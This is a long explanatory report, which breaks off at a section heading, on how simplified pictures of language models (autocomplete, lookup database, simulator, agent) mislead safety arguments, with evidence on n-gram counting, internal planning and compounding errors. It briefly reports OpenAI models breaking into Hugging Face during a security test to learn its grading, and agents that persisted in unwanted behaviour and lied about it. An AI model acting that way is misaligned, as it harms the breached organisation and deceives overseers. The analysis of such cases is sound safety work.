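# How toy models of language models mislead arguments about their safety

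## What a language model is and what a toy model of one leaves out

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Researchers, companies and critics disagree about how dangerous these products are or may become, and much of the disagreement comes from short descriptions of what a language model is. Some people think of it as autocomplete, a database or a compressed copy of the internet. Others think of it as a simulator of characters or an agent with its own goals. Each description makes some conclusion about safety look obvious, and these conclusions conflict.

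A dispute from September 2026 is typical. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of training at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, left his job and told Wired that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". His fears came partly from an incident that July, in which models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a security test. Coxon described the break-in as "part of a general strategy" by the models to learn how the test would grade them. Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, objects to describing models this way. He calls language models "text extrusion machines" and argues that a story about a scheming model takes the blame off the people who designed it. The technology writer Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, sees AI as "poorly-programmed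 cloud software" and thinks it cannot do the things Coxon worries about.

All three are talking about the same software. Coxon pictures an agent, and an agent with aims gets more dangerous as it gets more able. Salvaggio pictures a machine that emits text, so he sees the danger in the companies that build and run it, though he grants that asking what a model is "trying" to do can be useful. Each picture leaves out some of the engineering, so it helps to understand the engineering first.

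### From text to a deployed system

The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers train it on a very large body of text by comparing those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The measure of error, known as the loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token:

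loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the three errors are 1, 2 and 3 bits, and the loss is their average, 2 bits. The loss would be the same if the model had given each correct token a probability of 1/4, as in a choice among four equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Training makes a huge number of small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, and each change is meant to lower the loss slightly. The formula doesn't specify how the network should compute its probabilities.

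To produce text, a program around the model picks one token, adds it to the input and runs the model again. The rule for picking tokens is chosen separately from the model. The program can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random, with a setting called temperature that controls how often unlikely tokens appear. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the cautious "assistant voice" comes largely from such settings and from long hidden instructions, and is not a fixed property of the model.

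A model with only this training is a base model, and it makes a poor assistant. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, ran GPT-2, an early and weak base model, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The model continued the phrase as if it came from the middle of a history book, with an invented president who was the first "ever to resign under fire". That is a reasonable continuation, because the answer seldom follows such a fragment in ordinary text.

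Post-training turns the base model into one that responds to instructions. One method trains the model on instructions paired with good responses that people have written or selected. In another method, which uses reward, the model writes its own answer instead of learning to predict an existing one. The answer is scored, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from human preferences between answers or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. A post-trained model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but after training on reward, those probabilities favour whatever has tended to score well rather than estimating how an existing text would continue.

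Both methods change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skill. Lin uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to show that it is only partly right to imagine, as people often do, a neutral core with a removable filter on top. In the official app, filters on the company's servers interrupt or overwrite answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The weights were also trained to censor, so the downloaded model still refuses some questions when run without the app. Independent groups retrained the weights on uncensored answers and got a model that refused less and reasoned about as well as before.

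People use a language model as part of a deployed system, which also includes instructions, tools, some form of memory and a loop. In the loop, the model writes text that the surrounding program recognises as a command, such as one to search a database or run code. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then uses that result to predict further tokens, which may include another command. The model's weights stay frozen throughout, so any information carried from one step to the next is kept in the input or in outside storage.

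A genomics test that Lin cites shows how much the tools around a model matter. GeneGPT, a model with access to the databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information, scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Piper gives a more everyday example. She told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that a game she was modifying had crashed and that a screenshot was on her desktop. It found the newest screenshot, read the error message and fixed the fault while she did her own work.

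### Five toy models and the argument they share

In this report, a "toy model" is a deliberately simplified description of a language model that people reason from in place of the real system, the target. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use the term for a very small network that they train because it is simple enough to take apart. They can run and measure that network and discover properties they didn't expect, whereas a description such as "it's just autocomplete" has only the properties that people give it.

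Five of these descriptions do most of the work in arguments about safety.

- Autocomplete: the model does what a phone keyboard does, on a far larger scale, and guesses the likely next word.
- Lookup database: the model has stored what it read and hands back the entry that matches the question.
- Compressed internet: the weights are a blurred copy of the training text, an image with some mathematics behind it, since a program that predicts text well can also store it compactly.
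- Simulator: the model continues whatever scene its text sets up, and any goals in that text belong to the characters.
- Agent: the model has goals and chooses its actions for their effect on those goals.

The choice among these pictures matters because people's conclusions about safety tend to depend on it. *Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the differences. People who see AI as a tool think it is safe by default and dangerous only through misuse. People who see it as an agent expect the danger to grow with capability. People who see it as a simulator worry that it may behave well only because it happens to be portraying someone who behaves well.

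Simplifying is reasonable, since nobody can reason directly about billions of weights. *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* (WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues, 2025) makes a fair case that a pure type such as "agent" or "simulator" is useful for thinking about a system that mixes several. It adds that people easily misunderstand each other when they hold different pictures without stating them. Several of the slogans also began as careful, limited claims. "Stochastic parrot" was shorthand for a broad critique by the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues, covering the scale of the models, the origins of their data and the harms of human-sounding text. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) notes that people now apply the phrase to models quite different from those Bender's paper discussed.

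Replacing an exciting picture with a dull one does not help much either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes proposals to stop talking of artificial brains and to think of language models as cultural technologies, similar to libraries, the internet, markets or bureaucracies. That may well mislead fewer people about whether a chatbot has feelings. But a language model can run commands on someone's computer and a library can't, so a reader who reasons from libraries will miss anything that depends on this ability.

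Arguments from a toy model to a verdict on safety nearly always have the same four steps, though writers rarely spell them out:

1. The toy has feature F.
2. In the toy, F brings about consequence C.
3. The target resembles the toy.
4. So the target has C.

A toy model can be reliable for some conclusions and misleading for others, as a metro map is. Two stations may be far apart on the map, with two changes between them, but only five minutes' walk apart on the street. A visitor who concludes that the trip is long and takes the metro has read the map correctly. The mistake was to assume that the map preserves distances, which the designer gave up to make the lines easy to follow. The same map is completely reliable for counting changes of train. So there is no general answer to whether the target resembles the toy. The toy gives good reason for a conclusion only if the features that produce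 the conclusion are also present in the target. Even then, something the toy left out, like the street between the two stations, may invalidate the conclusion.

The economics writer Noah Smith made an argument of this form in Noahpinion's *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023). He argued that a chatbot only produces talk, and only when somebody asks; that a thing that only talks can do harm only by persuading people or teaching them something harmful; and that language models are chatbots, so they have no plausible way to end humanity. He named the exception himself: such models could not deal with a banking system "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Companies then built systems that act on other software. Three years later, in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, Smith wrote that he would still have been right if he had said "chatbots", since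 a chatbot is a kind of interface and a language model is the technology underneath. He had missed that computer code is also a language, and that a model that writes code can do so from start to finish with nobody in between. The first two steps of his argument still hold, but the third was wrong because language models are not just chatbots.

The same form turns up in alarming arguments. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, takes one apart in Newport, in *When it Comes to AI*|.

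The biologist Bret Weinstein argues that a baby learns language by listening and in time becomes conscious, so a language model, which learns language from text, will become conscious too, if it isn't already. Babies and models do learn words in similar ways, as Newport grants. But the comparison doesn't show that learning words makes a baby conscious, or that the model has whatever does.

### Four things a toy model may describe

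Newport's own reply, though, draws a conclusion about the whole system from a description of the network alone. He argues that a trained network is static, performing the same fixed computation for every word, and that a deployed model therefore cannot run "little experiments". The weights are static, but a system that writes a program, runs it, reads the error and tries a different fix is running little experiments in any ordinary sense, even with frozen weights.

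Slips of this kind are easy to make because a description of a language model can be about any of four things:

- the training objective, meaning the quantity that training pushes up or down
- the internal mechanism, meaning the computation that turns the input into probabilities
- the form of the output, which is a string of tokens
- the behaviour of the deployed system, meaning what happens when model, instructions, tools, memory and loop run together

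Knowing a language model's training objective seldom tells us what mechanism it uses. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction without making people think about reproduction when they do sums. He also reports a study in which a team at Anthropic looked at how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is itself a token, so this is ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers found that the network represents quantities such as the position along the line on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody could have inferred this from the loss formula. This study of one narrow task reveals little about the rest of what Claude computes, but it does show that a simple objective doesn't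 imply a simple mechanism.

The form of the output is just as poor a guide to behaviour. Salvaggio describes language models as extruding text, but he accepts that a machine whose text opens applications or executes code has acted in the world, whether or not it intended anything. Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 points higher than those who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later trial, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately before the AI combined their assessments, and accuracy rose to between 82 and 85 per cent, compared with 75 per cent with conventional resources.

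Some long-running disputes shrink once it is clear which of the four each side means. Piper writes that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors, and one of her readers replied that every language model is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader is right about the form of the output, but Piper is right that the objective changed during training and that the old objective is a bad basis for forecasting what the finished system will do.

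"Autocomplete" accurately describes how a base model was trained. "Lookup database" and "compressed internet" are claims about mechanism, meaning what the weights hold and how the model uses it. "Simulator" began as an account of base models, and how far it still applies after post-training is an open question. Lin pairs each popular slogan with the distinction it blurs, but ends up calling language models "simulators of discourse and task performance" himself. "Agent" is the hardest to classify. It may be a claim about behaviour, that the deployed system keeps working towards some outcome and changes course when blocked, or a claim about mechanism, that the weights contain a lasting goal which the system would carry from one situation to the next. Logs of what a system did can be enough to establish the behaviour without being enough to establish the lasting goal.

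## Autocomplete: the argument that a word predictor cannot plan or deceive

Nobody thinks a phone keyboard makes plans, so if a language model is the same kind of program on a larger scale, it seems odd to suspect the model of planning. Autocomplete is the easiest of the five toy models to examine because engineers spent decades building language models that did work by counting which words follow which.

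### Predicting words by counting

Those older programs are n-gram models. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and the model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, give the standard formula, which for n = 3 comes to this:

P(c | a b) = count(a b c) / count(a b)

The probability that token c follows "a b" is the number of times "a b c" occurs in the training text, divided by the number of times "a b" occurs. Suppose the whole training text is three short sentences, with each full stop as a token of its own:

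> the cat sat on the mat . the cat saw the dog . the dog sat on the cat .

The word "the" occurs six times. "Cat" follows it three times, "dog" twice and "mat" once, so a model that uses only the previous word (n = 2) gives them probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The phrase "on the" occurs twice, followed once by "mat" and once by "cat", so a model that uses the previous two words gives each a probability of 1/2. "Cat sat on the" occurs only once, followed by "mat", so a model that uses the previous four words gives "mat" a probability of 1.

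Even this tiny model can write a sentence that is not in its training text. With n = 2 and "the" as the first word, it produces "the dog sat on the mat" with probability 2/6 × 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1/6, or 1 in 36. So writing new sentences is not good evidence that a language model does more than count word sequences.

The formula fails when the context never occurs in the text. For "the dog saw the", it gives zero divided by zero. The usual remedy is to back off, which means dropping words from the start of the context until the rest occurs in the text. Here the longest match is "saw the", which occurs once and is followed by "dog", so the model writes "the dog saw the dog".

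Longer contexts give sharper predictions, but most possible long sequences never appear in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five. A training text of 1.4 trillion tokens can contain at most one in 220 billion of them. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, so this ratio overstates the problem, but even the sequences that do occur are too many to store easily. Liu and colleagues estimate that a five-token table for such a text would take up 28 terabytes, and the size grows almost exponentially with sequence length.

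They avoided this by replacing the table with a sorted index of every position in the training text. Their program finds the longest stretch that matches the end of the current context and counts what came next. They tested it on human-written documents, using an index of 360 billion tokens with overlapping material removed. They scored a prediction as correct if the program gave the true next token a probability above one half. It was right 29 per cent of the time when it looked back four tokens, 47 per cent when the match could be any length, and above 75 per cent when the match was at least 15 tokens long. It was good at finishing long words, stock phrases and names, and poor at recalling facts.

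Even with a perfect record of hundreds of billions of tokens, counting alone correctly predicts a little under half of the tokens in ordinary text, which is a respectable score for that method.

### Why every language model is a Markov chain

People sometimes express the autocomplete picture mathematically by saying that a language model is "just a Markov chain". A Markov chain is a system that moves between states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the present one. The counting model with n = 2 is a Markov chain whose state is the last word.

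Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any language model with a limited context is a Markov chain too, if a state is defined as all the text in the model's context window (the text it can read at once). Each step adds a token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest one. The model's probabilities depend only on the text in the window, so the Markov property holds.

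A model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible inputs. Zekri and colleagues trained a small network of this kind on 40 binary digits, in which each new digit depended on whether the sum of the previous three was even or odd. They then gave the network all 14 inputs and recorded its complete behaviour as a 14-by-14 grid of probabilities. The same grid for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would have about 10^9,632 nonzero entries. GPT-3 trained on 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, far too few to fill such a grid by counting, so the network has to compute each row as needed, and the theorem does not specify how.

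A chess program running on an ordinary computer is a Markov chain in the same sense, if its state is everything in the computer's memory, yet it searches many moves ahead. So we can't tell whether something plans just from knowing that it is a Markov chain, unless its states are small, as in a table of word pairs.

The theorem does have one consequence that sounds ominous for the model. In the long run, a chain of this kind forgets where it started and settles into a fixed pattern of probabilities. After n tokens, with a window of K tokens, the gap between the chain and that final pattern is at most

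(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from any full window to any other in K steps. The 14-state network needed about 300 steps at a temperature of 1. But GPT-3 has more than 10^9,600 possible full windows, so ε is smaller than 10^−9,600, and the formula promises nothing about any text that anyone will ever generate.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the different meanings of the "parrot" slogan, makes the opposite mistake. It states that language models are not Markovian and that even GPT-2 had internal states no Markov process could describe. But the network computes those states from the text in the window, so the process is Markovian if the state is the whole window. If a deployed system also keeps notes in a file, the process is still Markovian once the state includes the file. The essay is right in the narrower sense that a modern language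 model is not a chain over the last few words with probabilities read from a table of counts.

### How much of a transformer counting can explain

A model that doesn't consist of counts might still behave as if it did. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measures how closely transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, do so. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then tried to match its predictions with counting rules.

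Nguyen's rules are slightly more flexible than plain n-grams. For each of the last seven tokens, a rule can keep the token, drop it or allow any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what followed exactly those words, and another counts what followed "the", then any word, then "dog". That gives 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The chosen rule gave the same most likely next token as the transformer 78 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent with a different measure of closeness. With a larger model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 68 per cent.

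These numbers are easy to misread, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the transformer's answer, and with 378 rules to choose from, one will often match. He calls his rules a description, not an explanation, since nothing in them tells us in advance which rule will apply. Plain back-off, which needs no such hindsight, matched the transformer 56.7 per cent of the time. Nguyen also thinks leading models clearly go well beyond rules like these, and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

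The share of a model's predictions that counting explains also changes during training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models taken during training. They tested how well three simple quantities account for the probabilities each snapshot gives to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to the words around it.

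Early on, the three together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variation. That share then fell, most of all in the largest models, but never below half. In that later phase, the larger models also began to beat the smaller ones on standard tests. So the autocomplete picture describes a model less accurately as the model gains the abilities that people worry about.

The autocomplete comparison is partly right, even for trained models. Michaelov and colleagues found that models keep giving too much probability to common words, and they cite earlier work in which large models continue with a familiar phrase even where the context calls for another word. Someone who thinks of a model as autocomplete will expect these errors, unlike someone who thinks of it as a careful reasoner.

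For safety, average agreement across all words is the wrong way to compare a counting rule with a language model. Most tokens in most texts are easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "because of". The few hard tokens determine whether a computer program or a set of instructions works. A counting rule could match the model on nine tokens in ten and still miss everything that made the text useful or dangerous.

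### From "only predicts" to "cannot scheme"

The safety argument has four steps:

1. A language model only predicts the next word.
2. A thing that only predicts the next word has no plans or aims.
3. To scheme is to pursue an aim while hiding it from people, and that takes plans and aims.
4. So a language model cannot scheme.

The argument is invalid because "only predicts" changes meaning between the first step and the second. The first step is true if the phrase describes the form of the output and the objective in the first stage of training. The second step needs it to mean that the model does nothing internally except link recent words to the next one. That is true of an n-gram model, as anyone can check by reading its table of word probabilities, but the training objective doesn't tell us whether it is true of a transformer.

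The training objective gives some reason to expect more than word association, because some tokens are very hard to predict without working something out. For example, a program that adds up a column of figures will predict the total better than one that remembers similar columns. Similarly, fraudsters' emails and trial transcripts are full of people who are hiding something, and it is easier to predict such a person's next sentence by keeping track of what he knows and what his listener believes. Training on prediction can therefore reward some of the abilities that deception needs. This doesn't show that a given model has those abilities, let alone that it would use them for a purpose of its own, but knowing that a model predicts words isn't enough to rule them out.

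The argument's first step, that a language model is a word predictor, also fails for a model trained on reward. Such a model no longer estimates how an existing text would continue, so the step holds only as a description of the model's output.

### What researchers found inside

The second step is a claim about mechanism, so researchers can test it by looking inside a network and changing what they find. An early and much-cited test used Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small transformer only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Its only task was to predict the next move, so it is about as pure a case of next-token prediction as one can build.

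The network learned to predict legal moves almost without error. To test whether it was only remembering common sequences, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and tested the network on those games. It proposed an illegal move only about 0.02 per cent of the time.

They then trained a much smaller program, called a probe, to read the state of each square of the board from the network's internal activity. The probe was wrong on about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter when it read an untrained network. But a probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so the researchers also altered the network's internal activity until the probe read one disc as having changed colour. They left the list of moves as it was. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. On average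 they contained 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on that board, against 2.68 without the intervention. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, which a table of past games could not contain.

This network, known as Othello-GPT, is a counterexample to the claim that a next-token predictor must contain nothing but links between tokens. It is weaker evidence about planning, because most of the training games consisted of random legal moves, and looking ahead to a win would not have helped the network predict them. The network and its world are also very small, and it proves only that training on prediction can produce a mechanism beyond such links.

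The evidence about planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how it writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise the second line and look for a rhyme only on reaching the last word, rather than pick that word first and build the line towards it.

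The researchers found that the model planned the end of the line in advance. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, patterns of activity that stand for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". When they injected a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led sensibly to "green", although the word didn't rhyme. They repeated the injection in 25 poems, and the model ended its line on the injected word about 70 per cent of the time.

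The pattern affected words in the middle of the line as well as the final one. The expected ending therefore helped determine the words leading up to it, which is planning in a plain sense of the word. The researchers find such patterns by studying a simplified replacement that imitates the original network, and they report that this gives a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they carried out the interventions on the original model, so the result doesn't rest on the replacement alone.

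Planning a line of verse is much simpler than planning a deception, but it shows that "a word predictor cannot plan" is false as a general rule. It leaves open how far ahead any model plans and about what. A deployed system may not need to do much of its planning inside the network. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) describes how reasoning models, which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering, use their own text to support further reasoning. Such a model can split a problem into parts, try one approach, detect an error and try another. Once a plan is in the context, every later prediction can depend on it. A system could follow a fifty-step plan this way even if its network never planned past the end of a line.

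Deception takes more than planning. A false statement is deceptive only if it depends on its likely effect on somebody. A counting model can produce a false sentence, but it can't adapt that sentence to what a particular reader believes. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* refers to research in which agents acting autonomously persisted in behaviour that their developers didn't want and lied about it. That research and the agent break-ins of July 2026 are evidence about how deployed systems behave, and this evidence directly contradicts the conclusion of the four-step argument, whatever one thinks about the aims behind the behaviour.

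### The octopus and the sum

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), is the best-known scholarly case for the limits of word prediction, and it also contains that case's clearest failed forecast. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on the form of language, meaning anything observable such as marks on a page, cannot learn its meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and the speaker's intent, which is about something outside language. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is the expression and i is the intent, and they define understanding as getting from e to i. A language model's training data contains only the e's, so in their view it lacks the information needed to learn the pairing.

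They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is superb at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict how B will reply to almost anything. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

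The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends the kind of praise B used to send after similar messages, and A may well accept that. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer requires linking words to things, as well as some creative thought.

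Bender and Koller tried the bear scene on GPT-2. The advice in one of its five completions was to "punch the bear, and then run faster to the store". In another, it was to place the sticks over one's head, which would supposedly stop one's heart and remove all fear. In an appendix, they also asked for the continuation of "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave the numbers seven, six, ten and five, and the other was dialogue with no number in it. Bender and Koller concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

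Such predictions about behaviour are rare in the debate, and this one failed almost at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI, reported GPT-3's results in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper. After a few worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in the test right, and about 80 per cent of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17.

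It matters that this was GPT-3, because Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and they expressly exempt systems trained on other tasks. A current assistant can add three and five and give sound advice about bears, but it isn't a counterexample on their terms because it has been through post-training. The original GPT-3 does qualify, as does Minerva, which Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google built in 2022 by giving a language model further next-token training on scientific and mathematical text. Minerva solved about half the problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. Its makers searched the training text for the problems it did best on and found no trace of them. When they changed the wording or the numbers, the model did no worse.

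The mistake had two sources. The first was that five completions from a single weak model are too little evidence for a claim about every model of a kind. The second was the toy model, the octopus. Bender and Koller consider the objection that, with enough text, the octopus might keep up the pretence without learning meaning. They reply that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses. But a system that has learned a procedure, unlike a lookup table, doesn't need to memorise every pair. A procedure for addition, for example, covers sums that nobody has written down.

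They could reply that worked sums on web pages might give a model partial access to the meaning of arithmetic. In the same paper, they discuss a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, and grant that such code includes tests which pair a program's inputs with its correct outputs. They say a learner equipped to recognise these tests would have partial access to meaning. This reply would preserve the principle that pure form is not enough to learn meaning, but very little real training text is pure form. The web is full of recipes with results, questions with answers and bug reports with fixes, so we can no longer use the principle to predict what a model trained on web text will be unable to do.

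They make a similar allowance for translation. They write that if a model trained only on separate texts in two languages came to translate as well as one trained on matched sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless translation turns out not to require understanding. Anyone may choose the second option, but if we decide that a task doesn't require understanding whenever a model masters it, we can't use a lack of understanding to predict what the model can do. The victim of a machine-written fraud also loses the same amount of money whether or not the machine understood the term "bank transfer".

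A later study, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tried to separate meaning from familiar word patterns. It gave models written descriptions of invented languages whose rules run against ordinary usage, with no examples of correct output. It tested GPT-4o, OLMo, Qwen with and without its reasoning mode, and a base version of Llama, with 50 attempts per model for each rule. Every rule was clearly followed by at least one model, and most rules were followed by most models. Some translations matched the answer key exactly.

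Llama, the only base model, shifted in the right direction less than the others, so the result is weaker evidence about pure word prediction than about models with further training. All the models still favoured familiar phrasing. The study presents its finding as proof that these systems do some abstraction through meaning, but does not claim that they understand as people do.

### What the parrot paper claimed

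The slogan for the autocomplete picture today is "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. It comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning".

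Most of the paper is about other problems, such as the energy that training consumes and the fact that the people who suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit from the models. It argues that the size of a training text does not make it representative. GPT-2's data, for example, came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. The paper also warns that companies were collecting more text than anyone could document, and that readers trust fluent output too much because they supply its meaning themselves. In one of its examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

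None of these criticisms depends on the parrot description being right. A data centre uses the same electricity whether its model stitches text together or reasons. The police would have arrested the man whatever mechanism had produced the translation, as long as they relied on it. Some of the worries are more serious if the parrot description is wrong, because a more capable model writes more convincing propaganda. Readers can therefore reject the sentence about stitching and still accept nearly all of the paper, and accepting that sentence gives them no reason to feel reassured about the harms described in the rest.

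The slogan is hard to define as a theory of what models can do because people use it for several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* separates seven of them and gives a verdict on each. The right-hand column of this table adds what each claim would imply about danger if it were true.

| Name in the essay | Claim about language models | The essay's verdict | What it would imply about danger |
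|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They are Markov chains over tokens | Dead | Nothing, since a chess program is a Markov chain too |
| Optimization-artifact | Their skill is brittle and collapses in unfamiliar situations | Ill or dead | Less ability to cause harm on new tasks, more accidents |
| Unreasoning | They have the wrong kind of inner process for reasoning | Ill or dead | Nothing, unless the lack shows in behaviour |
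| Frozen | They cannot revise their beliefs | Dead | Trouble adapting when a plan fails |
| Teleological | They have no real goals | Ill | No scheming, if "real" covers every goal that affects behaviour |
| Social normative | They cannot answer for what they say | Caged and unkillable | Somebody else has to be responsible |
| Spiritual | They lack some ingredient that no computation supplies | Unkillable | Nothing about behaviour |

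Only the teleological claim supports the reassurance about scheming, so evidence for the other claims does not strengthen it. In practice, people switch between the claims. The essay uses the researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for groups that share a slogan but mean different things by it. Someone who has lost the argument about brittleness can switch to accountability without appearing to have changed their claim.

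The essay lists the teleological claim as "ill" in its table, but in the text calls it "dead" if it is meant as an empirical claim, and otherwise a matter of what one is willing to count as a goal. The evidence supports something in between. Some deployed systems do have goals in the behavioural sense, which is the sense that matters for whether they can do damage during a task. It is still an open question whether any of them also has a lasting goal.

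The people who coined the phrase now disagree about what language models can do. According to the essay, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in their 2025 book, treat the models as "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete" and refuse to apply words such as "understanding" and "reasoning" to them. In a paper from the same year, Mitchell and other colleagues argue on safety grounds against building autonomous agents, and assume that the systems can do far more than parrot.

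Kempt and Lavie agree that the description is out of date. They think "stochastic parrot" suited early language models, which lacked the step-by-step reasoning training that came later. They object to using it now because people who know little about the technology may picture a parrot and underestimate what it can do, which leaves them more exposed to its risks and less inclined to ask for regulation. They offer this as a possibility and cite no survey to support it. If they are right, a phrase coined as a warning about powerful companies now makes it easier for those companies to avoid oversight.

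## Compounding errors: the argument that long tasks are out of reach

Even someone who accepts that language models plan and reason may doubt that one could do a week's work without going wrong. The best-known argument for this doubt comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made it. His only premises are that the model writes one token after another and sometimes makes a mistake, so the argument doesn't depend on what happens inside the network.

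### The formula and its half-life

LeCun presented the argument at a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model adds each token it writes to its own input before it writes the next. Each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is correct only if none of them goes wrong:

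P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being correct. For 1,000 tokens the chance is 0.004 per cent. The decline has a half-life, like radioactive decay. Setting (1 − e)^n equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln 2 / e

because −ln(1 − e) is very close to e when e is small. The half-life is about 69 tokens at an error rate of 1 per cent and 693 at 0.1 per cent.

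LeCun repeated the argument in September 2025. In slides quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, he wrote that language models "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." and "are not controllable", and that the exponential decline is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Those statements are about the quality of answers and about control, but other people extended the argument to long tasks. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) reject the argument in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, but note that people have used it to predict a hard ceiling on what such systems can do. Such a ceiling would be reassuring in one way, since a system that goes wrong within a few hundred steps can't carry out a long and complicated crime. The claim about control, however, is alarming, because it implies that any long run will eventually leave the range of acceptable behaviour.

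LeCun has since added a different objection. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he complained that almost no AI agents can predict the results of their own actions, and said this might be dangerous. This claim is about what the systems represent, so it has to be judged separately from the formula.

The algebra is correct, so any fault must lie in what it assumes about errors. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions:

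- The error rate is constant, so the thousandth token is as risky as the first.
- Errors are independent, so one mistake makes the next neither more nor less likely.
- Errors are unrecoverable, so one wrong step spoils everything after it.

### What a small gain in accuracy is worth

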